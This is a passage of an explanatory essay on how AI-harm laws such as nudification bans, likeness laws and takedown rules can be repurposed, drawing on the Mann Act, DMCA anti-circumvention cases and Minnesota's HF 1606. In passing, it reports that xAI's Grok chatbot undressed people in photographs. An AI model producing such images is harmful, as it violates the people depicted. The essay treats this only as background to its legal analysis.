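# How laws against AI harms get repurposed for surveillance or rent-seeking, and which drafting choices prevent it

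## What repurposing is and how to recognise it

Repurposing is the use of a law, or of a system built to comply with it, for an aim other than the one lawmakers gave when they passed it. The risk is greatest in laws against harms that nearly everyone condemns, where opposing a bill is politically difficult. Many AI bills are of this kind, including those against fake sexual images, cloned voices and chatbots that hurt children. A US law passed in 1910 also targeted such a harm, and it is old enough that courts and historians have documented much of what followed.

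Congress passed the White Slave Traffic Act, or Mann Act, to stop traffickers from forcing women into prostitution. The House committee behind the bill wrote that the bill "aims solely to prevent panderers and procurers" from doing this, and that Congress did not intend it to help the states suppress immorality in general. But the Act made it a felony to transport a woman across state lines for prostitution, debauchery or "any other immoral purpose". In 1913 federal prosecutors in California used that last phrase to convict Caminetti and Diggs, who had taken two women from Sacramento to Reno as their mistresses. Nobody alleged that money changed hands. Caminetti received eighteen months in prison and Diggs two years, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both convictions by five votes to three in *Caminetti v. United States* (1917). The majority thought the words plain, and held that neither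 the Act's name nor the committee's report could narrow them.

The Department of Justice had taken the opposite view a year before the indictments, and Congress had not amended the Act in between. In the earlier case, a man had paid for a woman to travel from Illinois to Minnesota for an affair, and the Attorney General agreed with his district attorney that the Act did not cover it.

### Neighbouring terms

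Political scientists call this kind of change conversion. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the term for cases in which political actors redirect institutions or policies toward purposes beyond the original intent. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change, as when inflation erodes a minimum wage that Congress does not raise. AI laws may well suffer from both. A definition of "synthetic media" that fits the tools of 2026 could cover most edited photographs ten years later. That would be drift rather than repurposing, because nobody would have redirected the law, and the remedy would be to update the definition.

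Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or its data to uses beyond the original one. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each step looks like a small extension of the existing use, but together the steps produce a different system. Koops treats the phrase as an accusation that opens a debate, so the label alone does not prove the new use wrong.

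An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that definitions of this sort make creep look like an exception, when expansion is the normal way algorithmic systems operate. If so, a bill that creates a database should limit its use from the start. The limits are also needed if expansion is rare but imperceptible, because legislators will not vote on a change they have not noticed.

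Rent-seeking means gaining income through legal privilege instead of by producing something of value, as when a company lobbies for a safety rule that only its own product can meet. The privilege may be planned from the start, as in the alliances of moral campaigners and quiet profiteers that economists call "bootleggers and Baptists". Rent-seeking is also repurposing when someone later discovers that they can profit from an old statute.

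### Three routes to a new use

A law is repurposed most simply when people its sponsors never had in mind use the text exactly as written, as the California prosecutors did. In civil law, these people are usually plaintiffs or the companies behind them. For example, Congress wrote the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 against business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that the phrase covered union organising, as Hacker and colleagues recount.

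A system can also acquire new targets. When the Mann Act passed, the Bureau of Investigation, which later became the FBI, had sixty-one special agents and worked mostly in the mid-Atlantic states. Enforcing the Act led it to set up field offices and local representatives in every state, according to the historian Jessica Pliley's *Policing Sexuality* (2014). *A Moral Quarantine*, a study of the Bureau's White Slave Division, reports that the Bureau also recruited a volunteer corps of local officers to supervise the movements of more than 30,000 women in the sex trade. Pliley argues that this work was central to making the Bureau a national agency capable of the political surveillance it later carried out against labour, leftist and civil rights organisers. The state ran that system itself, but modern statutes more often require private companies to build one, for instance to scan files or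 check ages. Whoever can later compel those companies can have the system used against other targets.

Finally, a court or a later legislature can widen the law. The words "any other immoral purpose" came from a 1907 immigration statute, and the Supreme Court had already applied them to a man who brought a foreign woman into the country to live as his concubine. When Congress reused the words in 1910, the *Caminetti* majority presumed that it knew of this reading. A drafter who reuses a phrase from an older statute therefore also takes on its case law. In *Cleveland v. United States* (1946), the Court heard the argument that *Caminetti* had read the Act too broadly, but still followed it and applied the clause to polygamy.

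### Overbreadth and open extension

Overbreadth differs from repurposing. An overbroad law covers too much from its first day, whether or not anyone ever exploits the excess. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) thinks apps that undress people in photographs deserve social shunning, but he still calls Minnesota's ban on them "ridiculously overbroad". Readers can check that complaint against the bill's wording on the day it passes. Showing that a law has been repurposed also requires a record of how people used it. The two problems often occur together because later users can exploit the excess wording.

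Some later changes are also legitimate, because a legislature may decide in public that a law should do more than it did. In the *Child Sexual Abuse and Pornography Act of 1986*, the U.S. Congress replaced the phrase "any other immoral purpose" in the Mann Act's main offences with sexual activity that is itself a crime. It also replaced "woman or girl" with "individual", so that the Mann Act now protected men and boys. These changes went beyond the aim of 1910, but it is hard to see an abuse in them, since both houses passed a bill that stated the new scope openly. Lawmakers who slip a wider scope into an unrelated spending bill have a much weaker claim to the same defence. However, the 1986 changes did not restore the committee's focus on coercion, and they made the Mann Act's reach depend on whatever sexual conduct other criminal laws forbid.

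### Why these bills get less scrutiny, and the reply

Justice McKenna, dissenting in *Caminetti*, wrote that any measure to protect women from degradation "finds an instant advocate in our best emotions". He was warning judges, but those emotions influence legislators more strongly. Anyone who questions a clause in such a bill risks looking indifferent to the victims or friendly to the offenders, so the vague words at the end of a list survive. The bill's title also helps them survive, because it describes the worst offender while the operative text may reach many other people. McKenna added that blackmailers were already profiting from the threat of prosecution. The majority answered that this, if true, was a matter for Congress, and Congress left the phrase in place for another 69 years.

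Victims' advocates make a strong point when they reply that someone predicts misuse of nearly every protective law. Such predictions are easy to make, and companies that would have to pay for compliance have an obvious reason to make them, while the harm continues. Pliley describes Hewitt Ratcliffe, a gambler who beat his wife when she refused to prostitute herself, then lived off her earnings from city to city. Local police could not easily reach offenders who kept moving, but Ratcliffe was jailed under the Mann Act in 1920. If fear of misuse had defeated the bill in 1910, federal agents could not have brought that case.

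*The Slippery Slope*, a University at Buffalo summary of research by political scientists, grants that "what's next?" is a stock argument but reports that the slide it predicts can occur because of the way people learn. So a bare warning that a law will be repurposed should not count for much. A warning should count for much more if it names the clause, its likely user and an earlier law in which similar wording was misused. Such a warning usually supports amending the bill, which harms victims far less than defeating it.

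### A test in four parts

Calling something repurposing is a factual claim, and four pieces of evidence support it:

1. A documented original aim. For the Mann Act, the House report supplies it.
2. A documented later use outside that aim. The convictions of Caminetti and Diggs involved neither payment nor force.
3. The clause or system that made the use possible, here "any other immoral purpose".
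4. Reason to think the use would not have happened anyway. Caminetti's counsel told the Court that all the states had long treated such affairs as misdemeanours, so that the Act turned a minor offence into a felony. An advocate was speaking for his client, which makes this the weakest of the four.

The fourth part is often the hardest to satisfy. In 1913 an all-white jury convicted Jack Johnson, the first Black heavyweight boxing champion, under the Mann Act (Associated Press, *Donald Trump pardons heavyweight boxer Jack Johnson for 1913 conviction*, 2018). He served ten months, and the White House said many view the case as a racially motivated injustice. If race drove the case, his pursuers might have found another charge without the Act, so the Act would have been their tool but not the cause of the prosecution.

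The test can also weaken a popular example of repurposing. Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, lets police search a property and notify the owner later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that 51 of more than 11,000 requests for such searches in 2013 concerned terrorism, as Common Dreams (2014) reported. The U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* counts 16,987 warrant requests in a year, with drug offences behind 72% of warrants. But section 213 applies to evidence of any crime, and federal appeals courts had approved some delayed-notice searches in drug cases before 2001. The figures therefore show a gap between the case officials made for the power and its everyday use, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of these searches the Patriot Act caused.

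### The selection problem

The foundation's figures come from federal reports, so anyone can recount them, but a critic chose which power to count. Campaigners against surveillance have little reason to list laws that were used only for their intended purpose, so readers who learn about repurposing from their lists will overestimate how common it is. Such lists can prove that a kind of repurposing happens and show how it works, but they can't show how often it happens.

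Pliley's history is useful here because it is critical of the Bureau but still includes the Ratcliffe prosecution, a case within the Act's purpose. Pliley also shows how quickly the Bureau could move from protecting a woman to policing her. When agents went after Ratcliffe a second time, his new wife insisted that she had chosen prostitution herself and refused to testify, and they began to regard her as his accomplice.

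Counts of misuse are also biased downward, because they miss people who give in without going to court. A man who pays a blackmailer leaves no court record, and neither does a website owner who deletes a lawful post after a threatening letter. The best corrective is to measure the share of all uses that fall outside the law's aim and to compare the law with similar ones that were not repurposed, but few statutes require anyone to collect the numbers.

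### AI harm laws and the decisions behind them

Most AI harm laws fall into four groups. Laws on intimate deepfakes deal with AI-made sexual images of real people. The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, invites victims to report platforms that fail to do so (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Likeness laws give people control over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Election deepfake laws restrict deceptive AI-made depictions of candidates or require labels on them. Chatbot laws mostly aim to protect minors, and twelve states enacted one covering companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot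 Laws*, 2026). Brennen (*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026) counts more than 100 new state AI laws of all kinds by July 1.

Two legal terms matter for nearly all of them. A private right of action lets private parties, and not only the state, sue for violations. The Take It Down Act has none for its removal rule, which the FTC enforces, so neither an honest victim nor someone who sends a bad-faith complaint can sue the platform under the Act. Statutory damages are sums fixed by law that a violator owes for each violation, without proof of loss. They help people whose faces appear in fake videos, who can seldom prove a financial loss. But at $5,000 a violation, a thousand copies come to $5 million, and a defendant facing that figure may settle a weak claim. The NO FAKES Act, a pending federal likeness bill, would expose platforms to as much as $750,000 per work, according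 to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

Drafters face the decisions in roughly this order. They first define the offence, because its breadth determines how far the rest of the law reaches. They then set the duties on platforms, which may have to remove material on request and perhaps scan for it or block it. Age checks and reporting duties leave data behind, so the bill needs rules on reuse. If it creates rights in a voice or a face, it has to settle who can own them. Drafters can then decide who may sue and for how much, work out who profits from the cost of compliance, and choose whether the law should expire or be reviewed on a set date. The NO FAKES Act raises almost all of these questions.

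## Defining the offence: anti-circumvention law and bans on nudification software

The Mann Act was applied to private affairs because Congress ended a list with a vague phrase. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) led to lawsuits over printer cartridges and garage door openers because it did not explicitly require any connection between breaking a digital lock and piracy. Film studios and software companies wanted the section because one person who stripped the copy protection from a disc could put perfect copies online for everyone else. They could not sue every copier, so in 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the lock. Courts have disagreed ever since about whether to read a connection to piracy into the offence.

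### How section 1201 works

The text, available as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, contains three prohibitions:

1. Nobody may circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Cracking the encryption on a film is the standard case.
2. Nobody may make, sell or otherwise supply a tool for getting past such a measure. A tool falls under the ban if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. Any one of these is enough.
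3. Nobody may supply a tool for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, chiefly locks on copying. Congress banned only the tools here, since a person who makes an unlawful copy already infringes copyright.

A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it requires users to apply information, a process or a treatment "with the authority of the copyright owner" to reach the work. That phrase attracted little notice for years, until a court relied on it to decide a large AI scraping case. To circumvent a measure is to decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority.

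The text of the anti-circumvention law does not require a plaintiff to show that anyone infringed a copyright. A critic might break the digital lock on a film she has bought in order to quote ten seconds of it. Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, may protect the quotation, but she has still bypassed the lock. Congress added a clause under which nothing in the section affects "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". But the critic faces a claim for circumvention, not infringement, so a judge can read the clause as no help to her. A savings clause meant to protect lawful users from a new offence has to name that offence.

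Congress also wrote exceptions for libraries, police, encryption researchers, security testers and programmers who need one program to work with another, and it lets the Librarian of Congress grant further exemptions every three years. The Librarian's exemptions cover only the act of bypassing a lock, so it may still be illegal for anyone to sell an exempt person the tool she needs.

### Printers, garage doors and the nexus requirement

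Lexmark, a printer maker, put a microchip on its toner cartridges. The chip and the printer each calculated a code, and the printer would not work unless the codes matched, as Mondaq's *Court Rejects Use of Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains. This kept out refilled cartridges from other firms until Static Control Components sold those firms a chip that imitated Lexmark's. Lexmark sued under section 1201, arguing that the exchange of codes controlled access to two copyrighted programs, a tiny one that estimated how much toner was left and a larger one that ran the printer. In 2003 a trial judge agreed and barred sales of the rival chip.

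The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit lifted that order in October 2004, in *Lexmark Int'l v. Static Control Components*. Judge Sutton, writing for the court, found that the toner program was probably not copyrightable, because its function left the programmer few choices. The printer program probably was copyrightable, but the codes did not control access to it, since anyone who bought a printer could read the program from its memory. Sutton compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front.

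Under that reasoning, a later manufacturer that also blocked the other ways of reaching its code might have won. Judge Merritt wrote separately to close this gap. EFF's *Big Win in Printer Cartridge Case* quotes his warning that companies like Lexmark could not use the DMCA together with copyright law in this way in future. He would have asked whether the defendant's purpose was to pirate protected works.

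Another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, had already required a connection between circumvention and copyright infringement in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (August 2004). Chamberlain made garage door openers whose remote controls sent a code that changed with each use. Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain said the remote bypassed an access control on the copyrighted software inside the opener. Nobody had copied any software, and the people using the remotes owned their garages and openers.

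The Federal Circuit reasoned that Section 1201 gives copyright owners a new ground for suing but no new property right. If a plaintiff needed only a lock and a copyrighted work behind it, any manufacturer could put a scrap of code behind a trivial lock and control who made compatible parts, regardless of antitrust law. The judges noted that on Chamberlain's reading, a burglar who disabled an alarm to enter a house with books in it would violate copyright law. They therefore imposed a nexus requirement, a reasonable relationship between the access and a right that copyright protects. A plaintiff must show that the access infringes copyright or makes infringement easier. Chamberlain could not show this, because its customers were entitled to use the software they had bought.

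Both suits pass most of the test for repurposing. The law's anti-piracy aim is well documented, the later uses had nothing to do with pirated films or software, and the clause that made them possible is easy to identify. The evidence that the law made a difference is weaker for Lexmark, which later used patent law against cartridge refillers until the U.S. Supreme Court stopped it in 2017. The company would have fought refillers with or without the DMCA, although it won an injunction under section 1201 that lasted well over a year.

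### The case against a nexus requirement

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers California, refused to follow *Chamberlain*. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, the game's maker, used software called Warden to detect such programs, and MDY designed Glider to evade it. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, so MDY was not liable for helping them infringe. It still held MDY liable under section 1201 for supplying a tool that got past Warden.

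The judges relied on the statute's text. Congress had banned tools that defeat access controls on "a work protected under this title", and separately banned tools that defeat measures protecting "a right of a copyright owner". The difference in wording suggested to them that the first ban did not depend on infringement. They thought *Chamberlain*, however sensible its policy reasons, had added a condition that Congress left out.

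There is also a practical argument against a strict nexus requirement. Such a requirement might excuse a customer who cracks a subscription service to watch films without paying, because watching a film at home generally does not infringe copyright. Congress plainly wanted to stop that customer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two Federal Courts of Appeals Interpret DMCA Anti-Trafficking Provision* (2004) adds that *Chamberlain* conflicted with a 2001 decision of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, in a case about software for decrypting DVDs. The Second Circuit judges thought the section did not concern what people did with a work after breaking the lock.

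The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, so a company's liability can depend on where a rival sues it. Congress could have prevented this in 1998 by adding two phrases, one limiting the ban to access that infringes or enables infringement and another covering people who evade payment.

### Scraping for AI

AI developers want text in bulk, and the companies that hold it want payment or control. Copyright suits over training are slow and uncertain, while a successful claim under section 1201 brings damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. So website owners have begun to argue that their defences against bots are digital locks.

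Some of these defences are too weak to qualify. Most sites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring such files. The judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass (Stein 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). It was the first ruling on that question in AI copyright litigation, according to Sookman (2025), *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*.

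SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025, challenges an unfamiliar browser to run a small piece of code and return information about itself. A person's browser does this without the user noticing, while a bot usually fails and gets no results. SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, sells Google's search results to other businesses. Google sued it in California in December 2025, alleging that it had beaten SearchGuard by disguising its queries as human ones and by sharing one solved challenge among many machines. Reddit had sued SerpApi in New York two months earlier, along with two other scraping firms and Perplexity, whose AI answer engine used SerpApi's data.

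The two judges ruled eleven days apart in July 2026. Before hearing evidence, each judge decided only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. They agreed on more than the outcomes suggest. The table draws on PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* and Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

| Question | Google's suit (dismissed July 20) | Reddit's suit (mostly allowed July 31) |
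|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works that others own? | Yes | Yes |
| Did SerpApi bypass SearchGuard? | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged |
| Is there a copyrighted work behind the lock? | Not on ordinary results pages, sometimes in information panels | Plausibly, since snippets of several sentences can be original enough |
| Did the copyright owners authorise the lock? | Google alleged no licence terms showing it | Reddit alleged terms that restrict use and require protection |
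| Must there be a link to infringement? | No, under *MDY* | Left open, and met in any case |

Google had described its results as publicly available information that only "often" comes with a panel that "may" contain copyrighted material. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers concluded that on many pages SearchGuard protected no copyrighted material, and she permanently dismissed that part of the suit. The panels do contain licensed photographs, as Google (2025) stressed in its complaint. But she found no facts to suggest that SearchGuard protected them "with the authority of the copyright owner[s]", a phrase that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026) quotes from the order. Google could try again on the claim about the panels.

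In New York, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the argument that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any human visitor can read, which was close to the argument that had beaten Lexmark. He reasoned that a facial-recognition lock that opens only for residents still controls access to the house. But he dismissed Reddit's claim under the ban on tools for defeating copying controls, because SearchGuard blocks entry but does not control what people do with the content afterwards.

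Google filed an amended complaint against SerpApi on August 10. Southern (2026), in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*, describes the terms Google added to show that owners had authorised SearchGuard. Rijo (2026), in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*, notes that Google dropped its claims about images in Maps and Shopping. SerpApi, in *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time*, points out that the only specific works Google identified were a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays, and argues that neither photograph is still in copyright.

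On November 9 Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint as well. *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that she rejected all four sources of permission Google had offered: its licence from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed partners and its own privacy policy. She gave Google until November 30 to amend again, or the case would end for good. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that she has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

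Reddit's licensing agreement with Google was thus sufficient in New York but not in California. Reddit had more to plead because it could combine that agreement with the terms under which users grant it rights in their posts, but the different outcomes still make the next case harder to predict.

The plaintiffs' claims of harm deserve consideration. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accuses SerpApi of overriding site owners' and copyright holders' decisions about who may use their material. Reddit (2025) alleged that the scraping firms had taken almost three billion results pages containing its material in two weeks. It also said that it had created a test post that only Google's search engine could find, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. If Perplexity can get posts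 this way, it has little reason to buy a licence as Google and OpenAI did, and Judge Engelmayer accepted this as a plausible loss. He was also struck by the effect on people who write about addiction, fertility or mental illness and later delete their posts, because Reddit can remove a post from its site but not from a scraper's database.

Critics reply that the money would mostly go to the platforms. Reddit's users write the posts and own the copyright in them, but Reddit collects the licence fees. Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* adds that Google became rich by doing to other sites roughly what SerpApi does to Google. This also matters legally, because Google can win only by pleading that its pages are full of other people's copyrighted work. *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* (Stan, 2026) suggests that refiling could expose Google's own scraping.

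The repurposing test supports treating Google's and Reddit's suits differently. Google's original claim covered plain links and facts, which copyright has never protected, so it fell well outside the DMCA's aim when it was passed in 1998. Reddit's claim is much closer to that aim. Judge Engelmayer wrote that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that the DMCA was meant to promote, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He also found that Reddit would satisfy a nexus requirement if there were one, which is some evidence that such a requirement need not defeat plaintiffs whose material has been copied.

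Google was stopped by the phrase about the copyright owner's authority, together with its own concession that much of what it guarded was not copyrighted. The authority requirement is a weaker safeguard than a nexus requirement because a platform can satisfy it by adding a sentence to its licences, but cannot write a contract that turns a lawful use into an infringement. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* already advises businesses to document their partners' authority to deploy protective technology.

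### Punishing conduct or banning tools

Section 1201 punishes both people who break digital locks and firms that sell the tools to do so. Similarly, an AI bill on fake sexual images can punish people who make or share them, or it can target the software used to make them.

The argument for banning the software is strong. CNBC reported in 2025 on a group of Minnesota women who discovered that a man they knew had used an online service to make fake nude images of more than 80 women. He did not appear to have shared the images, and because the women were adults, the police could find no crime. In such cases, a ban on sharing applies only after the images have been shared, if at all. It also leaves victims to pursue individual men while the service keeps selling fake nude images to others.

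Tool bans also catch more innocent people, because a tool has many users. Section 1201 limits this by considering a tool's main purpose, its marketing and its other uses, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a comparable primary-purpose test for voice-cloning software. These tests work well against an app advertised for undressing women, but badly against a general image generator that will undress someone on request and also has many harmless uses. Such general tools now account for much of the problem.

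### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota legislators passed HF 1606 with that problem in mind. The state Senate approved it unanimously, and only one House member opposed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on August 1. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate a realistic image that shows an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photograph did not.

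Each piece of that definition has consequences:

- "Identifiable person" excludes invented people, so software that draws fictional nudes is outside the law.
- The realism requirement excludes cartoons and crude composites.
- "Intimate part" depends on the list behind it. Minnesota's law on sexual assault has a definition that includes the groin and the inner thigh, which makes sense for unwanted touching. Applied to pictures, it could cover an edit that puts someone in shorts.
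- "Letting" users do it makes the provider responsible for what its customers do. An operator that blocks nearly all such requests could still be liable for the few that get through, unless courts read some requirement of knowledge into the word.

The prohibition does not mention consent or the purpose of the user or provider. It would seem to cover an app that shows a mastectomy patient, at her request, how a reconstructed breast might look, and an app that a performer uses on photographs of herself. Prosecutors may never bring such cases, but the civil penalty can reach $500,000 and victims can also sue for damages. A company facing those risks will probably refuse all such requests without waiting to learn how the state interprets the law.

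Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general in *xAI v. Ellison* three days before the law took effect. Its Grok chatbot had drawn worldwide criticism in January 2026 for undressing people in photographs. The company argued that the statute violates the First Amendment because it is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". A content-based law restricts speech because of what it depicts, and US courts usually strike such laws down unless the state shows that they serve a compelling purpose by narrow means. xAI has a financial interest in this argument, but the argument may still be right.

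A federal judge refused in September to block the law. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state, which has an interest in protecting the public from the spread of sexualised images, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. On October 2 the appeals court for the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction in a one-sentence order, without giving reasons. The injunction lasts only while xAI's appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) notes. The judges may have doubted the law's constitutionality, or may only have wanted to keep things as they were until they could hear argument, so the order is weak evidence of how the case will end.

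None of this is repurposing yet. Minnesota could enforce the law for only two months, and the complaint against it concerns the scope of its original wording. The immediate harm is to victims, because the state had no enforceable ban on nudification services that autumn despite almost complete political agreement on the problem. A narrower text would have given xAI much less to challenge.

### The narrower statute in *State v. Casillas*

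Minnesota already had such a text in its 2016 statute on nonconsensual intimate imagery, which also restricts speech by content. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld it in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas had used his former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts and found a video of her having sex with another man. He threatened to release it, and more than forty people later received it. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law, and the statute passed because a prosecutor must prove several things to convict.

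The defendant must have disseminated the image intentionally, so making or keeping one is not enough. HF 1606 applies as soon as software produces the image. Both laws require that the image show a sexual act or exposed intimate parts, and that the person in it be identifiable, either from the image or from personal information that appears with it.

They differ on the required state of mind. The 2016 statute requires that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person in the image did not consent to its dissemination. He must also have known, or had reason to know, that the image was obtained in circumstances where she could expect privacy. The statute does not require intent to harm her. Intent to harass makes the crime more serious, but a man who shares a video to amuse his friends can also be guilty. The court accepted this, which suggests that a law of this kind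 can survive without requiring proof of malice.

Finally, the statute exempts legitimate uses, including criminal investigations, court proceedings, medical treatment, reports of unlawful conduct, scientific research and matters of public interest. It also exempts commercial settings in which people pose willingly.

The privacy element will not transfer to AI images, because the scenes they show never took place. Minnesota's separate 2023 law on sharing sexual deepfakes instead requires that the sharer knew or should have known that the image was fake and that the person had not consented. That law covers only sharing, so it would not have applied to the man with 80 victims. *Casillas* also does not bind the federal judges in xAI's case. But a ban on making such images, or on supplying software to make them, could have borrowed the consent and knowledge elements and the exemptions and still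 covered him.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union took a route between the two when it amended its AI Act in 2026. The amendment expanded the Act's list of banned practices to include AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers companies that put a system on the market for that purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent such material, and people who use AI systems to create it. Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

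Its drafters therefore made consent part of the offence and gave general-purpose tools a standard they can meet. A firm that has taken reasonable precautions is not in breach just because one user got round its filter. The drawback is uncertainty, since regulators and courts will decide what "reasonable" means, and a large company can more easily afford to argue about it than a small one. A victim whose picture got through a decent filter may also have no claim against the provider, and would then have to find the person who typed the request.

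### A drafting checklist

Five elements of the offence are worth checking line by line, and each places a burden on the victim who has to prove it.

1. *Nexus.* The bill should tie liability to the harm in its title, so that bypassing a lock counts only when it leads to infringement or lets someone avoid payment, and supplying software counts only when it serves to make sexual images of real people who have not agreed. Victims can pay heavily for this. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself often cannot tell which app produced it. A presumption helps: once she shows that a service offers this function and that the suspected maker used it, the company should have to prove that its software was not the source.

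2. *Intent.* A requirement that the defendant meant to cause distress excludes people who do it for money or a laugh, and it obliges the victim to prove what was in somebody's head. "Knew or reasonably should have known" costs her far less, and it survived strict scrutiny in *Casillas*. For software, the three alternatives in section 1201 are a good model because a company's own advertisements can be enough, although a bill that uses them alone will miss general image generators. The EU's duty to take reasonable precautions fills that gap.

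3. *Consent.* An offence without this element will cover patients, performers and couples, and it gives its opponents their best example. Proving that one never agreed to something is difficult, so in civil suits the defendant should have to produce the consent. It should also cover the particular use. Someone who agreed to a swimsuit photograph has not agreed to an altered one.

4. *Identifiability.* This element is cheap, since most victims can show that people recognised them. The bill should count recognition by the victim herself or by anyone who knows her, and it should count a name or address posted beside the picture, because abusers often add one. A test that depends on recognition by the general public would protect celebrities and few others.

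5. *Exemptions.* They should name the lawful uses, such as medicine, news reporting, research and police work, and they should apply to the tool as well as to the person using it. Section 1201 shows what happens otherwise. An exemption gives an abuser something to hide behind, and "public interest" is the one he is likeliest to try. The bill can limit the damage by making each exemption a defence that the person claiming it has to prove, so that the victim need not disprove six of them before her case can start.

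## Removal on request: copyright notices, intimate images and deepfakes

Enforcing even a well-defined offence takes a prosecution or a lawsuit, and people may copy an image thousands of times before a court rules on it. Legislators therefore often add notice and takedown, which requires platforms to remove material after a complaint, usually without a court order. The complainant gets a fast remedy, but the person who posted the material gets no hearing beforehand, so it matters a great deal what happens when a complaint is false. The United States has had such a procedure for copyright since 1998 and for intimate images since May 2026, but Congress left most of the copyright safeguards out of the newer procedure.

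### How section 512 works

Section 512 of the DMCA shields online services from damages for their users' copyright infringements if they cooperate with copyright owners. Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. The services do not have to monitor what users post, but they have to act on complaints. For a site that hosts users' posts, the procedure has four steps:

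1. *Notice.* The copyright owner or an agent identifies the work and the offending material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only to being authorised to act for the owner.
2. *Removal.* The service must remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the person who posted it. The law sets no number of hours, but Terms.Law's *DMCA Takedown Counter Notice Demand Letters* (2025) puts the usual time at 24 to 72.
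3. *Counter-notice.* The poster can reply, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. She has to give her name and address and accept that the complainant can sue her in federal court.
4. *Restoration.* The service forwards the counter-notice and puts the material back 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant has sued in the meantime.

A service that ignores a valid notice loses its shield, and damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

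A false notice therefore keeps a post offline for at least two weeks, even if the poster replies at once and the service follows the timetable exactly. In October 2008, three weeks before the election, John McCain's presidential campaign complained that YouTube had removed its videos after broadcasters objected to the news clips in them. The campaign thought the clips were fair use.

Many people whose posts are removed never send a counter-notice. Loren (2011), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, found that most services' practices made counter-notices difficult to use. Having to give a home address also deters anonymous critics, because the service passes it on to the person they criticised.

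### Why the penalty for false notices seldom bites

Section 512(f) lets victims of a false notice recover damages and lawyers' fees from anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. Loren found that few such claims had been brought by 2011, and the best-known case since then shows why lawyers rarely recommend suing under it.

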